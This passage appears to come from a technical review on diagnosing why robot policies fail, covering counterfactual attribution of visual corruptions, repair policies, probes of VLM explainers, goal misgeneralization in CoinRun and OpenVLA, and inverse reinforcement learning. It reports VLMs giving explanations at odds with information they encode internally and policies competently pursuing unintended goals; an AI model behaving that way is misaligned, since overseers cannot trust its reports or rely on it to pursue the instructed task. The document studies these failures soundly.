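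A scripted controller introduced at most one fault per attempt, such as delaying one arm or making the push too shallow. The researchers then classified all 758 attempts using the simulator's trace, which includes the threshold.

| Class | What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The door opened | 174 |
| Wrong gesture | The key never turned far enough, or the push never reached the door | 198 |
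| Timing | The push was strong enough but never came while the key was turned | 133 |
| Force | The push came while the key was turned but was too weak | 134 |
| Two causes | The push never came while the key was turned, and it was also too weak | 119 |

A single delay could produce a failure with two causes, because the arm's normal push was already too weak for some thresholds. To check this class of failure, the researchers replayed its 119 attempts. Correcting only the timing opened the door in 3 attempts, lowering only the threshold opened it in none, and doing both opened it in all 119.

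Suppose the hand with the key was late, and the other arm had already made its usual push against a locked door. Whether that push was strong enough depends entirely on the hidden threshold, because on any given door the pushing arm follows the same plan and delivers the same force in every such attempt. Bonin and colleagues calculated that no passive reading of the attempt could achieve an AUROC above 0.500, which is chance. The probes they trained on individual sensors got no higher than 0.554, while a probe with access to the state of the latch reached 1.000. A better camera or a more capable VLM would not help, but repeating the attempt with the timing corrected usually would, because if the door still doesn't open, the push was probably too weak.

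The exact figure of 0.500 depends on the arm being scripted. A learned policy would push harder on some attempts than on others, and an unusually weak push would be some evidence of a second cause.

Many causes that the video doesn't show are recorded in other data. The joint positions of both arms identified which hand was late, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for either hand, but this failed when the arms started at random times. The force sensor on the pushing hand had an AUROC of only 0.398 when the other hand was late, because pushing against a locked door produces the same force reading whether the key is late or the push is too weak. A robot relying on that sensor would push harder when it should wait for the key.

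In a similar example, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* made a simulated robot drop objects by weakening its grip or by making the objects heavier or more slippery. A classifier using force and gripper readings identified the cause 98.6% of the time. The best image classifier was right about 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common cause. Images were bound to do badly here, since the simulator doesn't draw grip force, weight or friction. Still, an engineer should check the robot's other sensors before deciding that only an intervention can find the cause.

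### Repairing a failure without knowing its cause

Bonin and colleagues also tested how much a diagnosis helps with repair. They allowed up to two repair attempts for each of the 386 failures involving timing, force or both.

| Repair policy | Repaired on first try | Repaired within two tries | Attempts with a harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cause and correct it | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Correct one cause, then both if that fails | 200 | 297 | 323 |
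| Correct the true cause or causes | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Correct both every time | 297 | 297 | 386 |

The policy in the second row checks only whether the push and the turn overlapped. If they didn't, it corrects the timing, and if the door stays shut, it keeps that correction and also pushes harder. Within two tries, it repaired as many failures as a policy given the true cause. It repaired 86 more than the policy that named a single cause, and 78 of those were failures with two causes.

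However, the last row makes diagnosis look less valuable. Correcting both things every time, without any diagnosis, repaired the same 297 failures on the first try. Checking for overlap avoided 63 hard pushes, which matters only if a hard push might damage something.

Trying a repair to test a diagnosis makes less sense when a wrong repair is expensive. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* works through an example in which the right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 (including the cost of undoing it and trying again), and asking a person costs 3. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting immediately costs an average of

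0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 11 = 7.0

Asking a person first leads to an average loss of 5.4, including cases where the person gives a vague or wrong answer. With these values, the robot should act on its own diagnosis only if that diagnosis is right more than about 59% of the time.

### What the explainer encodes and what it answers

Even when a recording contains the cause, a VLM may not report it. Bonin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 8B two frames from the front camera and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late. They tried three wordings for each hand and scored the answers by how much more probability the model gave "Yes" than "No".

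| Late hand | AUROC of answers, worst to best wording | AUROC of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hand with the key | 0.468 to 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Pushing hand | 0.368 to 0.973 | 0.984 |

The probe could tell which hand was late from the network's internal activations just before the network answered. The activations therefore contained this information, even though some wordings produced answers at or below chance. A model can give a wrong explanation even when it encodes the correct information internally.

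Whether the network outputs "Yes" or "No" depends on one direction in its activation space. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to it, with cosines of −0.010 and 0.020. When the researchers first showed the VLM a successful attempt on the same door, the median AUROC of its answers rose to 0.971 for the hand with the key and 0.793 for the pushing hand. But removing the probe's direction from the activations barely changed these answers, so the VLM may have been using some other trace of the same information.

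*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* found that the order of the answer options can matter as much as the wording of the question. Another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when it was the last option, but in only 3% to 6% of cases when it was the first. An engineer can't treat an answer that depends this much on option order as a summary of the evidence in the images.

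Both experiments concern the VLM that watches the robot. The robots ran scripts, so there was no learned policy whose goal the VLM could have misreported.

### Measuring a cause by removing it

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, define attribution in terms of interventions. A cause is responsible for a failure to the extent that removing it would make failure less likely. They apply this idea, known as counterfactual attribution, to visual corruptions such as fog, blur and poor lighting:

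Δ_k = r(c; s) − r(c without k; s)

Here c is the set of corruptions present, s is the scene and instruction, and r is the probability that the policy fails. If Δ_k is 0.5, removing corruption k would lower the probability of failure by 50 percentage points. An extra object on the table might be easy to see but have a Δ_k close to zero, because it barely affects the policy's actions.

For an invented example, suppose a robot fails 90% of the time in fog and blur together, 80% of the time with either one alone, and 10% of the time with neither. Then:

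- Removing the fog gains 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.
- Removing the blur also gains 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.
- Removing both gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Removing only the fog or only the blur barely reduces failures, because the one that remains is enough to make the robot fail 80% of the time. Labeling either one as the sole cause would therefore be wrong. Dividing the credit by order of removal doesn't solve this, because whichever corruption is removed first gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.7.

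The opposite can happen too. If fog and blur were each harmless alone but together caused 90% of attempts to fail, removing either would gain 0.8. The two scores would then add up to 1.6, twice the gain from removing both.

OpenVLA behaves like the first example when the lighting and the camera angle both change. Sobolewski and colleagues estimate that correcting the lighting alone would reduce the risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the camera angle alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The measured reduction for correcting both was 0.85. The lock's two-cause failures follow the same pattern, since either being late or being too weak was enough to keep the door shut.

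Measuring these interactions requires many rollouts. Six corruptions can occur in 64 combinations, and each needs enough rollouts for a reliable failure rate. Sobolewski and colleagues ran 24 of them.

### Estimating the effect from one image

Running the policy again with and without each corruption is rarely practical once a robot is in use. Sobolewski and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate Δ_k from one camera image and the instruction. The model uses two sets of numbers, z_s for the scene and z_c for the corruptions, with a block of z_c for each type of corruption. A small network predicts the risk of failure from both sets.

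To estimate the effect of removing fog, the software sets the fog block to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and predicts the risk again:

estimated Δ_k = max(0, r̂(z_c; z_s) − r̂(z_c with block k set to zero; z_s))

where r̂ is the predicted risk. The result is meaningful only if a block of zeros represents an image without fog. The training encourages this in four ways:

- Each block has to predict whether its own corruption is present.
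- A penalty pushes the block towards zero when the corruption is absent.
- After a block is set to zero, the predicted risk has to match the average for training episodes without that corruption.
- The researchers strip information about corruptions out of z_s. Otherwise the network could find the fog there, and zeroing the fog block would change nothing.

The training data came from ten LIBERO tasks in which the robot handles a named object. For each policy, the researchers ran 2,500 episodes in which they changed the lighting, table or camera angle, or added objects, blur or fog, alone or in combination. They trained on 60% of the episodes.

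Three frontier VLMs served as baselines for the model, each scoring every corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10. The table shows results for episodes with more than one corruption. "Error" is the average gap between the estimated and measured Δ_k, and "regret" is the risk reduction lost by removing the method's top-ranked corruption instead of the one whose removal reduces risk the most.

| Method | OpenVLA error | OpenVLA regret | π0.5 error | π0.5 regret |
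|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised model | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.252 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.308 | 0.098 | 0.310 | 0.026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.292 | 0.107 | 0.307 | 0.026 |

The stronger VLMs were over 90% accurate at recognising which corruptions were present, so their errors came mostly from estimating the corruptions' effects. Sobolewski and colleagues conclude that VLMs' estimates reflect how damaging a corruption looks in general rather than how a particular policy responds to it.

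The errors make the VLMs look worse than they are. The researchers treated a responsibility score of 7 out of 10 as a prediction that the risk would fall by 0.7, which it is not. Regret is a fairer measure because it depends only on the ranking, and the two best VLMs had very little regret on π0.5. The VLMs also saw only one success and one failure for each corruption, while the factorised model had trained on about 1,500 episodes from the policy in question.

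The formula describes one scene, but the measured values are averages across all ten tasks and many starting positions. The comparison therefore shows that the model estimates average effects well, but not how well it attributes an individual failure. Some indirect evidence suggests that the model captures more than the averages. For example, its estimates change with the thickness of the fog, even at levels absent from its training data.

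When a real robot arm put a cube in a bowl, the model's estimates for four corruptions were all within 0.03 of the measured values. Near-darkness raised the failure rate by 0.96. An extra object raised it by 0.04, though GPT-5.6 Sol gave that object a score of 0.35.

The method covers only visual corruptions that the researchers listed in advance and labelled in the training data. A separate check can flag an unfamiliar corruption, with an AUROC of 0.88, but can't estimate the effect of removing it. When OpenVLA's images had no corruption, the model's failure predictions from the first frame were no better than chance (AUROC 0.510).

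OpenVLA put the bowl on the stove when there was no fog, blur or strange lighting. The attribution model would have no corruption to remove, and its list of possible causes doesn't include a misread instruction, a habit or a remembered location. An engineer could add some of these to the formula, but would then need a way to remove them.

### Correcting one capability at a time

Removing an internal fault is easiest in a system with separate parts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CanTest, which tests agents that follow instructions to navigate simulated houses. These agents have separate outputs for perception, memory, planning and decisions, and CanTest works out what each output should have been. An image-tagging model labels the objects in view, a record of earlier labels serves as the correct memory, and an expert with a full map supplies the route.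 The correct decision is the one that matches the agent's own plan.

When an agent fails, CanTest looks for the cause as follows:

1. It compares every output with the expected one and marks the errors.
2. It replaces one wrong output with the expected output, keeps all the earlier steps, and lets the agent continue from there.
3. If the agent now succeeds, that error counts as a cause of the failure.
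4. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest.

Suppose an agent walks past the bedroom because its perception output labels the door as a cupboard. CanTest corrects the label and reruns the task. If the agent then reaches the bedroom, CanTest classifies the error as a perception failure. The reviewers in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* also looked for the earliest decisive error, but they judged whether it was decisive from a recording, without rerunning the task.

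As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of whichever capability CanTest had blamed with the expected outputs. This repaired between 81% and 97% of failures, depending on the agent and the capability. Decision errors were the easiest to repair and memory errors the hardest. The researchers take the high rates as evidence that the expected outputs are accurate. But an error counts as a cause only if correcting it leads to success, so one might expect a rate of almost 100%. Some attributions may not hold when the agent runs again.

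A successful correction also doesn't prove that the corrected part was at fault. The planning expert has a map of the whole house, so its route could fix a failure in which the agent's planner had produced a sensible plan from bad perception output. Because CanTest corrects one error at a time, it would find no cause for a failure that needs two corrections, like the two-cause failures in the lock study.

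Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, encountered the problem of multiple causes when debugging teams of language-model agents. They re-examined 29 failures from a benchmark that blames each failure on a single step, and found the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of those, the agents had tried several approaches, each of which could contain its own decisive mistake. Different corrections could also repair the same failure. Ma and colleagues treat a diagnosis from a log as a hypothesis, edit the suspected message or plan, and rerun the task from that point. A repeated failure counts against the diagnosis only if the agents carried out the correction. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses.

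Similar substitutions are possible for a manipulation robot with a separate planner. *PAIR* (2026) tests a household robot in which a planner gives instructions to a VLA. In one test, the VLA receives a correct plan one step at a time. In another, the robot keeps its own planner, but scripted movements replace the VLA. With both substitutions in place, the robot completed all 40 test episodes, so the tasks were possible. Comparing the tests can show whether the planner or the VLA limits the robot's performance, but they treat the VLA as a single part, so they don't show why it fails when given a correct plan.

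The replacement also has to suit the rest of the system. π0.5 outputs its subtask as text before it moves, so a person can supply a different one. Black and colleagues had an expert choose the subtasks, expecting this to give an upper limit on performance, but the robot did better with the subtasks it generated itself. So if a robot still fails after a person corrects its subtask, the original subtask may have been the problem anyway.

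### What could be corrected in a single network?

An experimenter can change OpenVLA's input images and instruction, its output movements, or the activations in between, but OpenVLA has no object list or plan to replace. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) replaces activations with ones from a run with a different instruction.

The instruction is the easiest to change. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) keeps the scene layouts fixed and varies only the wording. If S(ℓ) is the success rate with wording ℓ, and ℓ₀ is the standard wording, the most that rewording can gain is

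max over ℓ of S(ℓ) − S(ℓ₀)

The risk of failure is 1 − S, so this is counterfactual attribution with the wording as the cause. If OpenVLA succeeded after someone reworded "put the cream cheese on the stove", the original wording would have contributed to the failure. If no wording worked, the cause would be less clear, because the policy might misinterpret every version, or it might interpret the instruction correctly but be unable to combine the movements.

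The choice of measurement also matters. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* points out that a success rate can't distinguish choosing the wrong object from failing to finish with the right one. Suppose rewording the instruction makes OpenVLA reach for the cream cheese and then drop it. The success rate stays at zero, even though the rewording changed which object the robot chose. An experimenter studying wrong choices should therefore record which object the arm reaches for.

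Changing the images given to a policy can show which parts of the scene affect the robot's movement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blurred random patches of π0.5's input images and scored each patch by how much the predicted action changed. π0.5 tended to succeed less often on tasks where its actions depended more on irrelevant parts of the image (correlation −0.77). In the stove case, this method could show whether the bowl was influencing the arm's movement. But it measures the effect on a single predicted action, and even a large change in one action may not prevent the failure.

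Changing the scene can prevent the failure without explaining it. If someone removes the bowl, OpenVLA can't put it on the stove, so the risk of that wrong-goal completion drops to zero, whatever made the network choose the bowl. The formula then attributes the failure entirely to the bowl's presence, but the engineer has learned nothing about the policy.

Corrections to the output work for a narrower range of failures. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026), a person watched a failed rollout and wrote a short correction such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". The software added this movement to the policy's own actions for that half-second, and then the policy continued alone. Retrying failed rollouts with these corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The study didn't test retrying without a correction, so some of these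 might have succeeded on a second try anyway. In one microwave task, a correction rescued 5 of 9 failures but also turned 8 of 41 successes into failures.

When a correction of this kind works, it shows that the policy could finish the task once the arm was in a better position, but not why the arm was in the wrong position. It also can't make the network pick a different object, and Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections only for failures in which the robot had the right target. They classify taking the wrong object as a perception failure if the instruction names the intended object, and as a misunderstanding of the task if the instruction describes that object by its position relative to something else. The failure with the bowl on the stove would be a perception failure because the user's request named the intended object.

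*ForkCast* (2026) considers when to change the camera view and when to correct the arm's motion, and notes that neither repair suits every case. If something is hiding the target, the robot may need a new view. If the target has moved, the policy's planned motion may no longer be useful. When one repair works and the other doesn't, that is some evidence of which condition caused the failure, but both conditions are outside the policy.

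Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (*Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, 2026) get closer to internal causes by changing a network's inputs in a fixed order. They ask a VLM factual questions about pictures, such as which country a palace is in. If the answer is wrong, they check whether the VLM recognises the palace by giving it the correct name and three wrong ones, and asking of each whether that is the palace shown. If it does, they ask the original question again with the palace's name in it. A correct answer now suggests that the VLM had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, while a wrong answer suggests that it didn't have the fact.

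These tests separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge, although the network has no module for either. Vo and colleagues call the labels operational and say they are not the true causes. For example, a VLM might recognise a palace well enough to pass the recognition check but not well enough to answer the question.

A similar test for OpenVLA might describe the cream cheese by its colour or position instead of its name. If the robot then put the right object on the stove, OpenVLA had probably failed to connect the name to the object. If it still moved the bowl, the new wording might have been unfamiliar. Vo and colleagues can rule out some explanations by asking the VLM what it recognises, but this isn't possible with OpenVLA, which outputs only arm movements.

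## Can behaviour alone show which goal a policy was pursuing?

Any judgement about which goal OpenVLA was pursuing has to start from its behaviour. A robot that freezes halfway to the cream cheese shows little sign of pursuing any goal. Carrying a bowl smoothly to the stove looks goal-directed, but several different goals, or none, could have produced the same movement.

### Failing at one goal or succeeding at another

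In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

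The character kept its skills but used them for something other than the intended goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralization. If it had died or got stuck, they would have called that a failure of capability. Among robots, stalling looks more like a failure of capability, and completing the wrong goal looks more like goal misgeneralization. The two failures also have different remedies. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it, whereas more practice at jumping would presumably not have helped.

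There are two definitions in common use. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in a new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, better explained by some goal than by a rule that involves no goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions:

1. In the new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal, meaning that someone could quickly tune it to do the task well.
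2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with another goal, meaning that it performs some other task well.

A robot that can't grip wine bottles might move a bowl whenever someone asks for the bottle. This could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability because their definition requires that the robot be able to do the intended task. Their definition also applies to any learning system, so it suits OpenVLA, which learned by copying demonstrations rather than from rewards.

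Srivastava and Aqlan call it an embodied case of goal misgeneralization when a VLA competently carries out an excluded task. That fits the instructions that forbade a task, since OpenVLA could have complied by doing any of the other nine tasks or nothing. The cream cheese task is less clear, because OpenVLA may not have been able to put the cream cheese on the stove. *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0* (2025) reports that mixing π0's internal text states raised its success on new combinations of tasks from 9% to 83%, so π0 had the necessary skills. The same may be true of OpenVLA, but a result for π0 can't establish it. The word "average" makes the other definition difficult to apply, because OpenVLA substituted a training task in only 5 of the 24 rollouts with new combinations.

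Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require the system to represent a goal, and they note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. In one of their examples, the language model Gopher saw ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables whose values it had to ask for. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. The researchers describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. Their definition gives no reason to prefer this description to "it had a habit of starting with a question", which fits the behaviour equally well.

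### Goal-directed or merely reactive?

Langosco and colleagues need to separate goals from habits, and they borrow a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper uses "agent" for a system described by the goal it pursues, and "device" for one described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A falling stone is best treated as a device, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe by the goal of winning, even if it only reacts to the current board. OpenVLA could therefore count as an agent, even though it reacts to the current image and instruction.

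The method compares how well the two kinds of description predict a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and movements:

p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of p(τ | d) · prior(d)

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was a square to reach. For each goal, the software worked out the best move from every position and gave a high probability to trajectories that mostly used those moves. A device was a rule that set the next move based on the last move and the kind of square directly ahead.

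| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the usual goal square, with the goal there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual square, with the goal elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit. The test separated the three purposeful trajectories from the aimless one. The test was easy because a script generated all four kinds and random wandering looks nothing like a shortest path. A robot arm that narrowly misses a cup would be harder to classify.

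The score also doesn't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one. Going to the usual square and going to the actual goal both score 0.9999, and the researchers know which is a failure only because they know where the goal was. When the goal is in its usual square, both aims lead to the same move at every step, so no calculation on that trajectory could separate them. A cream-cheese demonstration is ambiguous in the same way when the cream cheese is in its usual spot.

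The result depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. In an experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a system that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. A viewer might say it was trying to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were four coloured balloons, so the method could not have identified wall avoidance as the goal. The researchers accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. Langosco and colleagues add that it is hard to choose useful prior probabilities for goals, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

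Both problems would arise in the kitchen. If the list of devices included "repeat the trained bowl movement whenever the instruction mentions the stove", that rule would predict the bowl rollout about as well as the goal "bowl on the stove" does. Omitting the rule would make OpenVLA look more like an agent.

### Many rewards fit one policy

If an observer assumes that a policy has a goal, working out which one is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to recover the reward function R, which assigns a number to each state of the world, from a policy that behaves optimally. They found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same policy.

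Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the basic theorem. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a gives them under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state. The inequality means that switching to another action for one step never improves the outcome.

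If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for every policy, so any behaviour is optimal. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the sign of the left side, so the same policies satisfy the inequality. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it mostly harmless, because rewards that differ only in their units lead to the same choices.

Experimental unidentifiability is more of a problem. In their example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x and passes through a square y on the way. The reward may be only at x, or there may also be a smaller one at y. The same path is optimal in both cases, so the observer has to change the maze to find out which is true.

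All of this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes behaviour as the result of a planner p, which turns a reward R into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

It takes only a line or two to construct pairs that fit. Let π(s) be the action the policy takes in state s.

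- Use a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Then any reward fits, including zero.
- Use a reward R_π that gives 1 for the action π(s) and 0 for every other action, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In every state that action is π(s), so the planner produces π.
- Use the opposite reward, −R_π, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The action π(s) now earns −1 and the others earn 0, so the planner again picks π(s).

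The reversal works for any planner. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does whatever p would do, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The kitchen rollout fits both a competent planner rewarded for having the bowl on the stove and a perfectly incompetent planner rewarded for keeping it off.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, doesn't rule out the odd pairs. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because flipping two signs adds very little to a program. The pairs built directly from π are close to the simplest possible. The researchers also argue informally that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated than these pairs.

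Nobody seriously thinks that OpenVLA was trying to keep the bowl off the stove, because its developers trained it to copy successful demonstrations. An observer can't learn how it was trained from the rollout. It may, however, have represented the right outcome, cream cheese on the stove, and made a mistake in carrying it out. Even a usually competent policy can make a mistake on an unfamiliar instruction.

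### Four accounts of the bowl

There are at least four accounts of why OpenVLA moved the bowl.

- Misread word: the network treats "cream cheese" in this instruction as if it meant the bowl.
- Misidentified object: it reads the words correctly but mistakes the bowl for the cream cheese in the image.
- Habit: the scene, perhaps together with the word "stove", triggers the movement it learned for putting the bowl on the stove.
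- Different goal: it reads the words and recognises the objects, but it pursues "bowl on the stove" and would adjust its movements to achieve that.

Each predicts that the gripper goes to the bowl, lifts it and puts it on the stove. For any two accounts A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | rollout) / P(B | rollout) = [P(rollout | A) / P(rollout | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

If both accounts predict the rollout equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the observer's relative confidence in them doesn't change. Watching the video more closely helps only if the accounts predict different details.

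OpenVLA's failures on the familiar instructions narrow the possibilities a little, because all of them were stalls. If it regularly mistook the bowl for the cream cheese, it should often have gone to the wrong object when given the familiar instruction to put the cream cheese in the bowl. Any misreading or misidentification would therefore probably be specific to the new instruction.

The evidence on habits depends heavily on the scene. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) gave OpenVLA-OFT familiar scenes from LIBERO-Object, another part of LIBERO, with an instruction naming a new target. The policy never lifted the new target, and in 94% of episodes it lifted the object from training. With no instruction, it lifted that object in 90% of episodes. A habit tied to the scene explains both results well.

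The same explanation fits poorly in LIBERO-Goal, where the bowl failure occurred. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured how often policies completed a scene's original task when the instruction asked for a different one. OpenVLA's success on the original task fell from 76% to 0% across 250 rollouts, so the scene alone doesn't determine what the robot does there.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained policies in one layout and found that the scene largely determines whether the robot performs a task at all, and the instruction determines which one. Given empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, five of the six policies still completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Such a policy might respond to an unfamiliar instruction by performing whichever familiar task it associates with the words.

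*OGAM* (2026) found something similar in OpenVLA. The study generated 87 unusual instructions, and OpenVLA completed none of the 24 that a language model judged feasible. In 43 of the 87 episodes, it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training. Instructions that named the plate led it to handle the bowl, as in the familiar "put the bowl on the plate". The word "stove" may be linked to the bowl in the same way. These results make a habit tied to words more plausible than one tied to the scene alone, but misreading the instruction could produce the same substitutions.

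### What changing the environment can settle

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter can learn much more about an agent's goal by observing it in several environments. In the maze example, the agent's behaviour in one new maze shows that it will go to y for its own sake. Its behaviour in another shows that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

An experimenter who can build any environment out of the same states can systematically work out how much the agent values each state. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. On a scale where the worst state is worth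 0 and the best is worth 1, the remaining state is worth 1 − α. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each environment can test many states at once.

The procedure recovers any reward that isn't constant, up to a choice of units, but a reward of zero is still consistent with any behaviour. The procedure also requires an agent that behaves optimally in every environment. Experiments cannot rule out the reversed pairs, however many are run, because if p is the planner that turns a reward R into a policy, (−p)(−R) gives the same policy as p(R) in every environment.

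Other assumptions about competence can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, resolve the ambiguity for agents that give up some reward to act more randomly. How often such an agent takes its second-best action indicates how much worse that action is. But the assumption has to be close to right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

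A well-chosen change to the environment can still distinguish between two possible goals without recovering the whole reward. The CoinRun policy's goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the character went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, which rules out the wall as the goal. The network also had a component that estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. An observer who had looked only at that component would have wrongly concluded that the character was heading for the wall.

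### A test for the cream-cheese case

A small experiment of this kind could separate the four accounts of the bowl. It uses the LIBERO-Goal simulator and makes one change at a time:

1. Name another object: "put the wine bottle on the stove".
2. Describe the cream cheese without naming it: "put the small box on the stove".
3. Keep the original instruction, but have the bowl and the cream cheese trade places.
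4. Keep the original instruction, but move the stove, which is the target of the placement.

The table gives the object each account predicts the gripper will reach for, except in the last column, which gives where the robot will put the object down.

| Account | Wine bottle named | Cream cheese described | Objects trade places | Stove moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread word | Bottle | Cream cheese | Bowl | New stove position |
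| Misidentified object | Bottle | Bowl | Bowl | New stove position |
| Habit | Bowl | Bowl | Cream cheese | Old stove position |
| Different goal | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl | New stove position |

No two rows are the same. Including the wine bottle distinguishes a specific confusion about the cream cheese from a general tendency to put the bowl on the stove. The description has to refer to shape or colour, because a position such as "the object on the left" would let the policy find the cream cheese without knowing the word or recognising the object.

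When the bowl and the cream cheese swap places, the habit account predicts that the arm will go to the bowl's old position, pick up the cream cheese and put it on the stove. A success detector would record that the robot had followed the instruction. Li found that arms returned to the old positions of moved objects, so this could happen in practice.

As with reworded instructions, the experimenter should record which object the gripper approaches. Each changed scene also needs a control with the familiar instruction "put the bowl on the stove". If the arm goes to the bowl's new position in the control, the policy can handle the new layout. If it goes to the old position instead, that supports the habit account without relying on an unfamiliar instruction.

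A few informative rollouts can count for a lot. As an invented example, suppose that after the objects trade places, the habit account gives an 80% chance that the arm takes the cream cheese, and the different-goal account gives 10%. If the arm takes it in four of five independent rollouts, the evidence favours habit by

(0.8⁴ · 0.2) / (0.1⁴ · 0.9) ≈ 910 to 1

By contrast, repeating the original rollout five times would not change the relative odds of the two accounts. But the 80% and 10% are assumptions about competence. If a policy with the goal "bowl on the stove" often went to the wrong place in an unfamiliar layout, the 10% might instead be 50%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.6 to 1.

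A single run can also fit a mix of these accounts. The robot might reach for the bowl in its new position and then release it where the stove used to be, which would suggest that the reach adapted to the scene but the placement was habitual. *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0* and the *OGAM* results make it reasonable to expect policies to combine learned behaviours.

Misreading and having a different goal are the hardest to distinguish. The table gives them different results because a misread word should stop causing errors when the experimenter uses other words. But if OpenVLA read every description of every object as "bowl" whenever the stove was the destination, it would behave in all four tests just like a policy that understood the descriptions and still pursued "bowl on the stove". Shah and colleagues could call both goal misgeneralization if OpenVLA was capable of the instructed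 task. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the network represents the cream cheese as the requested object before it moves the bowl.

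## Does an end-to-end policy contain a goal that could be diagnosed?

A researcher who wants to tell a misread word from a different goal has to examine the network's activations. A linear probe isn't enough, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. A more direct test is to change the activations and see what the robot does.

### Copying activations from one run to another

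OpenVLA splits its input into tokens, each representing a patch of the image or a piece of the text. It stores a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, which 32 layers update in turn. The list for the last prompt token determines the first of the seven action codes. The network then produces the other six one at a time, each based on the input and the codes already produced.

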